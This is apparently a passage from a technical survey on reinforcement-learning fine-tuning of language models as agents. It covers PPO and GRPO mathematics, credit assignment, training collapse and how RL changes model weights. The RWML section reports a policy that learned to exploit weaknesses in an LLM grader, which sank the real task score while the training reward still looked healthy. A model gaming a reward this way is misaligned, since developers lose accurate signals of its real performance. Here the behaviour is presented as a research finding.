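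*Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LaMo, which combines GPT-2 with LoRA and deeper input networks. The model also continued to predict ordinary text during RL to preserve its language ability. Only 3.5 million of its 128 million weights were trainable. LaMo did better than versions with a frozen body or with full fine-tuning, which tended to overfit the recordings.

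LaMo beat the Decision Transformer by 13 points on tasks that give a reward only for success and by 15 on tasks that reward every step. A version of LaMo with random weights in place of GPT-2's achieved about two thirds of these gains. Most of the improvement therefore came from the larger network and the training method, and pretraining added about 5 points.

### A frozen language model in control of a robot

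Knowledge from text is of little use for controlling joints, which may be why the gains were modest. In *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*, Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) chose a setting where it should matter more. A simulated robot in an unfamiliar house receives an instruction in English, sees through a camera and chooses among 70 ready-made skills, such as going to a table or picking up a named object. Their system, LLaRP, passes the instruction and camera images through a frozen 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. LLaRP learns by trial and error in the simulator. In one test, the robot was told to find a tool to fix a loose screw in the sofa and bring it there. It found a screwdriver on the third table it visited and took it to the sofa.

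After training on 150,000 instructions, LLaRP completed 42% of 1,000 new tasks, while a similar network without pretraining completed 17%. LLaRP also needed only about a tenth as many simulator steps to learn (50 million against 500 million). It did better on reworded instructions (38% against 16%) and on tasks that required new behaviour (45% against 18%), such as putting an apple in the fridge only if the fridge is open. ChatGPT completed 22% of the tasks without further training, but it could not see the images.

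The network without pretraining had only 2 billion parameters, and the researchers trained all of them, so it was not an exact control. LLaRP scored higher than such a network in 43 of 55 Atari games, and its average score was three to four times as high. Since Atari games require hardly any reading, this advantage probably came from something more general than knowledge of language.

| Study | Task | Training of the pretrained body | Pretrained | Random start |
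|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Classifying photographs | None | 68.2% | 61.7% |
| Takagi | Hopping | All weights | 79.5 | 67.7 |
| Takagi | Walking | All weights | 71.2 | 71.0 |
| Shi and colleagues | Reward only for success | LoRA | 36.7 | 31.6 |
| Shi and colleagues | Reward at every step | LoRA | 58.8 | 54.0 |
| Szot and colleagues | New household tasks | None | 42% | 17% |

### When game rewards distort the meanings of words

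Freezing the body preserves what the model learned from text. *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that matters in text games. Its agents used ALBERT or RoBERTa, small language models that turn a text into a vector instead of continuing it. These encoders read the scene description and the available actions, and a second network learned to estimate the reward each action would lead to. The researchers either froze the encoder or trained it on the game's rewards too, as was done in most earlier text-game agents.

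Agents with frozen encoders scored much higher than fine-tuned ones, both in household games about putting objects where they belong and in the adventure game *Zork 1*. The fine-tuned agents also did not improve steadily. Gruppi and colleagues attribute this to what they call semantic degeneration. In *Zork 1*, "bloody axe" and "kitchen" appear together in a situation that earns a reward, and fine-tuning moved their vectors closer together, although the words have little connection elsewhere. The vectors for "egg" and "nest" moved away from the one for "chicken". Fine-tuning also made learning harder for the second network, because the same description produced different vectors as training went on.

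When the researchers reworded the descriptions with paraphrases and synonyms, the agent with a frozen encoder kept its score, while the fine-tuned agent did worse. Another agent converted each text into an arbitrary vector unrelated to its meaning. In the medium-difficulty household games, it scored 0.58 out of 1 with familiar vocabulary, not far below frozen ALBERT's 0.66. With new vocabulary it scored 0.15, while frozen ALBERT scored 0.65. A good training score alone therefore does not show that an agent is using the language model's knowledge, because an agent can learn a game by treating descriptions as arbitrary labels, though it can use almost nothing it learned when the words change.

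These results do not mean that developers should always freeze the model. The encoders were small, and the training objective did not penalize drift from their original weights, whereas RLHF usually includes a penalty for drift. GLAM, an early system covered in the next section, successfully trained a language model by RL in a text environment. *Prompts and Pre-Trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov) found that fine-tuning was crucial for robotics tasks but unnecessary for financial ones, although it described states in words for both.

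The claim about an ordinary RL agent is therefore accurate for LLaRP and for the text-game agents with frozen encoders. It is less accurate when RL changes the body, because the representation is then part of what the agent learns. It also fits poorly when a chat model writes its actions as text, because there is no separate agent on top of the model and the model's written reasoning can affect which action it chooses. A later section covers how much RL changes the representation in such models.

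### Using the model to supply rewards

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compares using a language model to choose actions with using one only to judge progress. In the first approach, GPT-4o chose the actions, aided by example solutions, step-by-step reasoning and a chance to criticise and improve its plans. In the second, Llama 3 compared pairs of situations and picked the one that showed more progress towards the goal, and PaliGemma did the same for images. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, as in RLHF, and a separate RL agent learned to maximise the reward model's scores without seeing the environment's own rewards.

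GPT-4o did about as well as the RL agent on web tasks, such as operating simple pages. It did much worse in NetHack, in the word game Wordle and in controlling a robot arm, although it was more capable than the models that supplied the rewards. To find out why, the researchers asked a model which of two observations would follow a given action, and which of two actions had led to a given observation. The model did relatively poorly on both tests, so it may be able to recognise progress without knowing what its actions will do. Its results on Wordle suggest that this wasn't the only problem.

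The rewards were especially helpful in a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal, similar to the room in the first section. The reward model rewarded the agent for picking up the key and opening the door. Trained on these rewards, the agent needed only a fraction of the steps it needed when its only reward was a point for reaching the goal.

The comparison gave the RL agent an advantage, because it could practise in the environment and GPT-4o could not. The experiment shows that a language model's judgments can be good training rewards, but it does not show that the language model would act worse than the smaller agent after the same practice. GPT-4o is also far behind the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026.

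Klissarov and colleagues tested four ways to obtain rewards from a language model. Preferences between situations worked best. The worst method set the reward equal to the similarity between the model's latent vectors for the current situation and for a description of the goal. Useful knowledge in a model may therefore be hard to extract just by comparing its vectors. In environments that the language model did not know well, fine-tuning it to judge situations preserved more of its earlier abilities than fine-tuning it to act.

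### Base, chat and agent-trained starting points

GPT-2 and LLaMA are base models, so the experiments with them don't show whether chat training makes a model easier to train by RL. More recent studies have applied RL to both the base version of a model and its chat-trained instruct version.

*Search-R1* (2025) trains models to use a search engine while answering questions. The instruct versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters started with higher scores and learned faster, but the base versions reached a similar level by the end. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) reports similar results for three model families with 7 to 24 billion parameters. After RL, the instruct versions led by only about 2% on average. *Intern-S1* (2025), which describes a scientific model, also reports a slight advantage for instruct versions.

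Chat training made a larger difference in *PEARL* (2026), in which a model turns a problem described in words into a mathematical optimisation problem and works with a program that solves it. Instruct models could go straight to RL, but RL on Qwen3-8B-Base was unstable and gave poor results. The researchers suggest that a base model first needs SFT to learn the required format. Their detailed comparison of training with and without SFT used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, though, so it doesn't show how much SFT would help a base model. For the instruct model, SFT before RL raised the score on one benchmark from 63.96 to 76.57 but barely changed the average over all benchmarks.

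Following a format matters more when a task has many steps. Suppose, in the room with the key, an invalid reply ends the episode. A model that always chooses the right move but writes it correctly only half the time will complete the nine-move route in one episode out of 512. RL then has very few successes to reinforce. If the model writes 99% of its moves correctly, it succeeds in 91% of episodes. A harness that tolerates errors, or one with a fixed list of actions like LLaRP's, reduces this advantage of chat training.

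A possible disadvantage of chat training is that it makes a model's replies less varied, so the model tries fewer different actions during RL. *Intern-S1* measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. On a set of mathematics problems, the base version had only slightly higher entropy before RL than an instruct version that had also received further pretraining.

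Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, cite stronger evidence that variety matters. In one study, models with higher scores after SFT did not reliably do better after RL. Another found that models with too much SFT produced less varied output and then improved less from RL. According to the survey, the chance of at least one success in many attempts predicts the result of RL better than the average score after SFT. To see why, suppose one model solves each task in 30% of its attempts, while a second always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average score. But if RL compares eight attempts at each task, the first model will have both successes and failures on 94% of tasks, and the algorithm can reinforce what the successful attempts did differently. The second model never has both on the same task, so it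 learns nothing from this method.

Chat training seems to help at the start of RL but make little difference by the end, provided the base model can produce valid actions. In the direct comparisons, the instruct versions did not end up clearly worse than the base versions, so any variety lost in ordinary chat training did not outweigh its benefits. But these comparisons used questions and mathematical problems, which require much less exploration than an unfamiliar game lasting hundreds of moves.

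None of these studies compared an agent-trained model with the chat model it came from. An agent-trained model should be better at producing valid actions over many steps, so more of its early episodes would earn rewards. But Ye and colleagues found that RL on ordinary tasks made small models explore less when they had no goal. Agent training might therefore help a model at the start in familiar kinds of environment but hold it back where it has to discover the rules. To test this, researchers would need to train a base model, its chat version and its agent-trained version for the same number of episodes in new environments. Many current instruct models are not ideal for this test because they have already had some RL on problems with checkable answers.

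## Training the model with reinforcement learning in the environment

RL fine-tuning repeats one cycle, often 100 to 200 times. The model plays a batch of episodes, the environment scores them, and the training program assigns credit to each part of an episode. The program then adjusts the model's weights, limiting how much the model can change per update and in total.

### One training cycle

ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating an object and putting it in the right place, is a common training environment. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) ran 128 copies of the game at once, in 16 groups of eight. The model had up to 50 steps in each copy and up to 512 tokens per reply, and it lost 0.1 points for each invalid action.

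In the record of an episode, the model writes the reasoning and actions, and the environment writes the observations. The training program must leave the environment's tokens out of the update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, lists forgetting to exclude them as a typical bug in many-turn training. With this bug, the model learns to imitate the output of its tools.

The program next gives each token the model generated an advantage, a number that is positive if the outcome was better than expected and negative if it was worse. The two most common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, differ mainly in how they estimate the expected outcome.

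### PPO and the limit on each update

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come from each situation. In its simplest form, the advantage of an action is

$$\hat A_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the action, $V(s_t)$ and $V(s_{t+1})$ are the critic's predictions before and after it, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the room with the key, suppose the critic predicts 0.2 just before the agent picks up the key and 0.5 just after. The move costs 0.05, so with $\gamma=1$ its advantage is 0.25. The agent gets credit for the key although the reward for leaving is still several moves away.

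PPO then changes the weights $\theta$ to maximise

$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

For a language model, each action is usually a single token, and the situation $s_t$ is all the text before it. The ratio $\rho_t(\theta)$ is the token's probability under the version of the model in training, divided by its probability under the version that played the episodes. $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the batch. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer end of that range, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2.

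Suppose the model gave a token a probability of 10% when it played. If the advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 12%, then stays flat. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 8% brings no further gain. Taking the minimum of the two terms keeps the full penalty when the probability has moved the wrong way, so the optimiser can still correct it.

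Without clipping, repeated updates on one batch can change the policy so much that it stops working. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring the initial random policy as 0 and the best result as 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

Clipping only limits the change from one batch to the next, and small changes can add up across a hundred batches. Many training programs therefore include a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as RLHF does. They subtract $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the objective, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0 when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different.

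### GRPO and groups without a success

For a language model, the critic is often another large network that takes up memory. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which saves that memory. The model attempts the same task $G$ times, and the average result of the group replaces the critic's prediction. The advantage of episode $i$ is

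$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

where $R_i$ is the episode's return and std is the standard deviation of the group's returns. Every token that the model wrote in episode $i$ gets this same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and usually adds the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure 0, and the model succeeds in two of eight episodes. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each success has an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx+1.73$ and each failure has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the advantage estimate depends on how a program computes the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squared differences by seven instead of eight gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

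If only one episode succeeds, its advantage rises to +2.65. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks on which the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) found that leaving out the division helped on harder tasks and made little difference on the others.

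If all eight episodes in a group fail, every return equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the algorithm gets no information about which actions were better. The same happens when all eight succeed, but then the model has less left to learn. A model that succeeds in 1% of its episodes will have at least one success in only 8% of its groups, and one that never succeeds will learn nothing about the task however long it trains.

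Before RL, developers can give such a model a short stage of SFT on demonstrations, often called a cold start, to teach it to succeed at least occasionally. They can also start RL on easier tasks, which provide some successes to reinforce. The skills the model learns on these tasks may then be enough for it to succeed occasionally on harder ones.

A chat model often completes enough tasks before training that RL can work without demonstrations. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter instruct version of Qwen2.5 completed 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks before RL. If every task had that success rate, about 28% of GRPO's groups of attempts at the same task would contain a success. GRPO raised the success rate to 72.8% overall, and from 0% to 53.5% on tasks that involve two objects. Training on the easier one-object tasks probably made the two-object improvement possible, since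 they require much the same skills and the model already completed 5.9% of them.

### Writing an action or scoring every action

In the systems above, the model writes a reply and the harness reads an action out of it. The alternative is to list all the allowed actions and calculate how likely the model would be to write each one. For a prompt $p$ and an action $a$ made up of tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the score is

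$$S(a)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}P_\theta(w_j\mid p,w_1,\dots,w_{j-1}),\qquad \pi(a\mid p)=\frac{S(a)}{\sum_{a'}S(a')},$$

where the sum covers every allowed action. Suppose there are two actions and each word is one token. The model gives the words of "turn left" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and those of "pick up key" 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The products are 0.40 and 0.162. Dividing each by their sum, 0.562, gives probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29.

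This method never produces an invalid action, but it favours actions with short names, because each extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1, even if the action is the better choice. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, corrected for this by dividing the logarithm of the score by the number of words. In the example, that changes the probabilities to 0.54 and 0.46.

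Dividing by the number of tokens would correct too much. A language model may split "chop" into "ch" and "op". In the researchers' cooking game, "ch" typically had a probability below 20%, but "op" then followed with a probability of 90% to 99%. Because the second token is nearly certain once the first is chosen, counting it as a full unit would give an unfair advantage to words that happen to be split.

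Scoring also requires a separate calculation for every allowed action at every step, and it is impossible when the action is free text, such as a search query. Most newer systems instead let the model write its reply, which leaves room for reasoning before the action but means the system has to handle invalid actions.

### GLAM, an early demonstration

Carta, Romac and colleagues used action scoring in their system GLAM, described in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They used PPO to train Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model with 780 million parameters, on a text version of BabyAI. In each episode, the agent had a task, such as going to an object, putting one object next to another or unlocking a door, in a room with eight irrelevant objects. The prompt contained the goal, six possible commands, the last three observations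 and the last two actions.

Flan-T5 reached a success rate of about 80% after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. A network of the same design without pretraining was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps, as was a much smaller agent of a type common in text games. A conventional PPO agent that received the room as symbols instead of text almost reached 40%.

The network without pretraining is an imperfect control because it chose actions through a new output layer, which it needed because action scoring failed completely without pretraining. But the difference is large, and another test suggests that some of it came from what Flan-T5 had learned about word meanings in pretraining, which left it less to learn by trial and error. When the researchers added useless commands such as "sleep" and "think" to a navigation task, Flan-T5 learned as fast as before, while the other agents slowed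 down.

The trained agent handled new objects well. Unfamiliar nouns did not affect its success rate, though invented names such as "faze dax" lowered it by 13%. The agent had much more trouble with new tasks and new words for its actions. When it had to pick up two objects in a given order, a combination it had not practised, it succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 7% for untrained Flan-T5 and 5% for random actions. It also succeeded 12% of the time when synonyms replaced the commands, such as "move ahead" for "go forward". With everything in French, it completed 2% of simple navigation tasks, while random actions completed 30%.

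Carta and colleagues also compared RL with imitation. They trained Flan-T5 by SFT on 400,000 moves by a program that always completes the navigation task. This model succeeded 73% of the time, while the model trained by RL for the same number of steps succeeded 82% of the time. In Schmied and colleagues' bandit experiments, by contrast, imitating a good algorithm worked better than RL. Imitation may have done worse on the navigation task because a perfect player never has to recover from a mistake, so its moves include no examples of recovery.

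### Credit for single turns

GRPO gives every token in an episode the same advantage, which matters more over 50 steps than in GLAM's short tasks. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRACE* that a failed episode may contain many useful actions, yet GRPO penalises them as much as the mistake that caused the failure. In the room with the key, an agent that fetches the key and then runs out of moves would become less likely to fetch it.

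Feng and colleagues address this with GiGPO. Eight attempts at the same task often pass through the same situation, so GiGPO collects the actions the model took there and compares the discounted rewards that followed. This comparison gives each action a step-level advantage, which GiGPO adds to the ordinary advantage of the whole episode.

In the online shop WebShop, another common training environment, suppose one agent looks at search results, clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it for a reward of 1. A second agent clicks "next page" from the same results and never finds the item. With a discount factor of 0.95, clicking the right item has a return of 0.95, clicking the wrong item 0.86 and clicking "next page" 0. GiGPO subtracts the mean of these returns to get step-level advantages of +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. The order is correct, but the wrong click still gets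 a positive advantage because a success followed it. GiGPO would need more episodes in which that click led to failure before it could identify the click as a mistake.

In ALFWorld, more than 65% of situations occurred more than once within a group, and the extra calculation added about half a second to a six-minute cycle. The method has less data to use where situations rarely repeat exactly, and if none do, it becomes ordinary GRPO. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the balance between the two kinds of credit at each step according to how improbable the model's reply was.

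Explicitly rewarding single turns is riskier. According to *What Broke & Why*, simple per-turn rewards that do not match the real quality of a tool-using agent's actions can lower its performance by up to 14 percentage points.

### How much the model gains

In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models in five kinds of environment without any demonstrations. They tried a standard version of RL and one that raises the limit on the number of turns during training. The table compares their results with those of Feng and colleagues. TextCraft is a crafting game based on recipes, and WebArena is a set of tasks on realistic websites.

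| Environment | Qwen2.5 model | Before RL | Standard RL | Refined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.5B | 4.1% | 72.8% | 86.7% (GiGPO) |
| ALFWorld | 7B | 14.8% | 77.6% | 90.8% (GiGPO) |
| WebShop | 1.5B | 5.2% | 56.8% | 67.4% (GiGPO) |
| WebShop | 7B | 7.8% | 66.1% | 75.2% (GiGPO) |
| TextCraft | 7B | 42% | 89% | 91% (growing limit) |
| Search questions | 7B | 18.8% | 34% | 38.3% (growing limit) |
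| WebArena | 7B | 9.8% | 22% | 26% (growing limit) |

The gains are largest in simulated worlds with fixed rules. In ScienceWorld, Xi and colleagues' model raised its score from 1.5 to 50.5. The improvement on WebArena was smaller, and the last step, from 22% to 26%, was only two more tasks out of 50. Xi and colleagues suggest that RL works best where feedback is clear and an agent can find ways to succeed by exploring.

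Part of the improvement in ALFWorld was possible without training. A prompting method that has the model reflect on its failures raised the 7B model from 14.8% to 42.7%. Still, the trained 1.5B model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached 60.3% in ALFWorld and 35.9% in WebShop without training in either environment. Size alone has not closed the gap between untrained and trained models. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters reached only 17.2% in WebShop without training in that environment.

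Training with almost any working RL algorithm makes a large difference, and switching to a newer algorithm adds less. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares four algorithms on ALFWorld with the same 1.5B model. GRPO reached 75.8%, and GiGPO, which adds step-level credit, reached 85.5%. A 2026 refinement of GiGPO reached 87.8%, and the paper's own method reached 90.1%.

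Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that a trained model did not make better moves throughout an episode. They put Qwen3-4B into identical situations before and after GRPO training and sampled 16 actions from each version. In Frozen Lake, they could calculate the exact value of every action, and in a programming task, they ran tests on the code. The trained version did better in only 42.8% of situations in Frozen Lake and 46.8% in the programming task.

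After the researchers inserted a wrong action, the trained version did better than the untrained version in about two thirds of situations. After the same mistakes, it completed 51.3% of Frozen Lake episodes, compared with 38.6% for the untrained version. In programming, it completed 38.5%, compared with 22.9%.

RL had mainly taught the model to recover from mistakes. Recovery takes extra turns, which explains why the trained model's lead shrank, and on some tasks reversed, when Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns. Relying on recovery is a concern when an agent can't undo an action, such as a payment. Varying the turn limit during training improved results under both short and long limits.

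### How training goes wrong

During many-turn training, a model's performance often improves at first and then collapses. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on bandits, Frozen Lake and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In the bandits, the models began with varied reasoning about what the arms might mean but later repeated the same phrases and choices, which the researchers call an echo trap. The model trains on its own text, so a phrase that happens to precede a reward becomes more common in the next batch and has more chances to be reinforced.

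The spread of rewards within a group often falls before the average reward does. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread fell sharply around step 40 and the average reward collapsed around step 90. The spread also falls when a model succeeds in nearly every episode, so developers need to check other measures too. A spike in the gradient, the size of the change computed from a batch, was a clearer but later sign of collapse, and the models rarely recovered after it.

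Training only on tasks with mixed results can delay or prevent collapse. When Wang and colleagues kept the 75% of tasks with the widest spread of rewards, training in Frozen Lake remained stable for 140 steps instead of 100. Training did not collapse when they kept only 50%.

A second kind of collapse is harder to notice because the reasoning still looks varied. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found models whose reasoning had almost nothing to do with the situation in front of them. Developers usually monitor entropy, which measures how much the model's reasoning varies for the same input. The total variety of the reasoning $Z$ over many inputs $X$ is

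$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X),$$

where $H(Z\mid X)$ is that entropy and $I(X;Z)$, the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. The first term can fall to zero while the second stays high. A model in the room with the key might then produce many different paragraphs about planning carefully, none of which mentions where the key is.

To detect this, the researchers take the reasoning from 64 prompts and calculate which prompt makes each piece of reasoning most likely. This usually identifies the right prompt if the reasoning depends on the situation, but only about one time in 64 if the reasoning consists of templates. Their best measure of this kind had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while the correlation for entropy was slightly negative.

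They trace the problem to groups with little difference in reward. When all eight episodes in a group fail, the advantages are zero, but the penalty for moving away from the starting model and any entropy bonus still change the weights. These terms affect all reasoning in the same way, regardless of the situation. Filtering out such groups improved both the reasoning and the results. *What Broke & Why* warns that a loss near zero may mean that the episodes within each group all received the same reward, not that training has finished.

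This cannot be the only cause of collapse. In *Turn-PPO* (2025), GRPO training of a Qwen3 reasoning model on WebShop crashed abruptly with or without the penalty. The paper suggests that estimating advantages from a few sampled episodes may be too noisy when each episode has many different turns.

Long episodes make instability worse. On search questions, Xi and colleagues found that a model limited to ten turns per episode improved faster at first than one limited to five, but then quickly collapsed. With five turns, training was stable, but the model stopped improving early. Their method starts with short episodes and lengthens them once the model has mastered the basics, which is another way of giving it easier tasks first.

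Training can also break the format of a model's actions. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), models began to confuse the special markers that open a tool call or end a message, so the harness could no longer read their actions. The researchers concluded that the models had not lost the underlying ability. SFT on tool-use examples before RL made training stable for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model still collapsed occasionally, but reached a much higher score first.

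### Learning to predict the environment first

Klissarov and colleagues found that a language model was relatively poor at predicting the results of actions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains this ability directly, before the model receives any reward for completing tasks. The method, RWML, first records what follows each action the model takes in the environment. The model then receives the history and an action, reasons about them, and predicts the next observation. A separate network turns the prediction and the real observation into vectors. The reward is 1 if the vectors are close enough and 0 otherwise, and GRPO trains the model on these rewards.

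The researchers used Qwen2.5 7B for ALFWorld and Qwen3 8B for τ²-Bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers by talking to them and using tools.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Prediction by SFT | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| Prediction by RL (RWML) | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| RL on tasks | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Prediction by SFT, then RL on tasks | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| RWML, then RL on tasks | 87.9% | 43.7% |

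RWML improved the models' actions even though it never rewarded them for acting well. In τ²-Bench, the share of invalid tool calls fell from 24.9% to 8.8%. Better format-following does not fully explain the improvement, because a control that rewarded only the format raised the ALFWorld score to just 15.1%. SFT on the same data made performance worse, at least until RL on tasks followed. SFT trains a model to reproduce the exact wording of an observation, whereas RWML rewards any prediction with nearly the same meaning.

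The method depends on a reward that is hard to cheat. Replacing the vector comparison with a large language model that graded each prediction between 0 and 1 lowered the ALFWorld score to 3.6%, well below that of the untrained model. The grader sometimes rewarded predictions that exploited its weaknesses, and RL reinforced those predictions. Allowing only grades of 0 or 1 reduced the damage, and the model scored 14.5%. The training reward can look healthy when this happens, so developers also have to check whether the model completes more tasks.

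Performance also depended on the quality of the recorded actions. In ALFWorld, 43.2% of the untrained Qwen2.5 model's actions were invalid, which made many of the recorded results trivial to predict. RWML normally leaves out most of the easy examples, and keeping them all reduced the score to 2.9%. Stronger models also benefited more from the training. On τ²-Bench, Qwen2.5 7B had difficulty using its new knowledge to make better decisions, while Qwen3 8B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved substantially.

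## What reinforcement learning changes inside the model

RL in an environment can raise a chat model's success rate from a few percent to more than 80%. The score alone is not enough to tell whether training added knowledge to the network or taught it to use what it already had. This question is also relevant to the claim that RL fine-tuning produces an ordinary RL agent working on a language model's latent representation. If that were true for models that write their actions as text, RL should leave the representation mostly unchanged, which researchers can check in several ways.

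Researchers can compare the model's weights before and after training. This shows exactly which weights changed and by how much, but not what the model learned, because single weights have no readable meaning.

Researchers can also track interpretable features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each number in a model's internal vectors helps represent many concepts, which makes the vectors hard to interpret. An SAE is a small extra network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and interpret each one by looking at the text where it is most active, such as paragraph breaks or units of measurement.

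In another method, researchers average the model's vectors separately for two kinds of situation, such as good and bad moves, and subtract one average from the other. They then add the resulting direction to the model's vectors while it runs, which is called steering, to see whether its behaviour changes. Unlike comparing vectors alone, steering can show that a direction affects behaviour.

### How many weights change

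Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten public models with the versions from which their RL training had started. Some were trained with PPO and GRPO, and others on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, a method the researchers also count as RL. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for SFT. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from a base model to more than 8,000 steps of GRPO, kept 86% of its weights unchanged.

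The changed weights were spread across nearly all layers. The researchers also calculated the rank of the change to each weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the matrix changed. It averaged more than 99% of the maximum. Most of the useful change could still lie in a few directions, because a tiny change in some direction adds as much to the rank as a large one, and sparse changes scattered across a matrix normally have almost full rank. This would be consistent with LoRA, which can work well in RL even though it allows only a low-rank change.

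To test whether the unchanged weights mattered for training, the researchers noted which weights had changed by the end of a run. They then went back to the starting model, froze the weights that had not changed and repeated the training. The second model's weights all came within 0.0001 of the first's, and its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 72.2%, against 69.8% for the first. This does not by itself reduce the compute needed for training, because finding the right weights took a full run. When only the random seed differed between two runs, about 60% of the changed weights were the same, compared with 37% expected by chance.

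Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparse changes mainly to training on text that the model would be likely to write. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left about 7% unchanged. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model made almost no difference. A model already gives its own text a fairly high probability, so raising that probability takes only a small adjustment.

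### How rounding hides small changes

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only seven bits for a number's significant digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. A weight near 0.02 can move only in steps of about 0.00012, so rounding erases any change smaller than half that. Some of the unchanged weights may therefore have received updates that were too small to store.

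Mukherjee and colleagues also treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. A weight near 0.001 moves in steps of about 0.000008, so their method could miss a change in a weight that small. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed limit with one that scales with the weight, so that any change in the stored value is detected. RL still left far more weights unchanged than SFT did, but the share for RL ranged more widely, from 36% to 92%.

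| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT on mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| The resulting SFT model | GRPO on mathematics and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT on mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO on mathematics | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO on mathematics | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Long RL on mixed tasks (two models) | 36.3% and 38.4% |

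When the researchers raised the learning rate, which makes each update larger, the apparent sparsity largely disappeared. They also cite a study in which storing the weights in a 32-bit format mostly removed it, without improving performance. Low precision therefore makes RL's updates look much sparser than they are. RL probably changes most weights a little, but only a minority of them enough to show up at low precision.

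Rounding affects both RL and SFT, so it cannot explain the whole difference between them. RL's updates must also be smaller or more concentrated. But part of the difference may come from the settings of the public training runs, since the learning rate alone has a large effect.

### Where the changes land

Zhu and colleagues see sparsity as a side effect of a more regular pattern. They compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and versions of RL. In all five, the changes formed similar stripes along rows and columns of the weight matrices.

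To describe these positions, the researchers split each weight matrix into simple parts,

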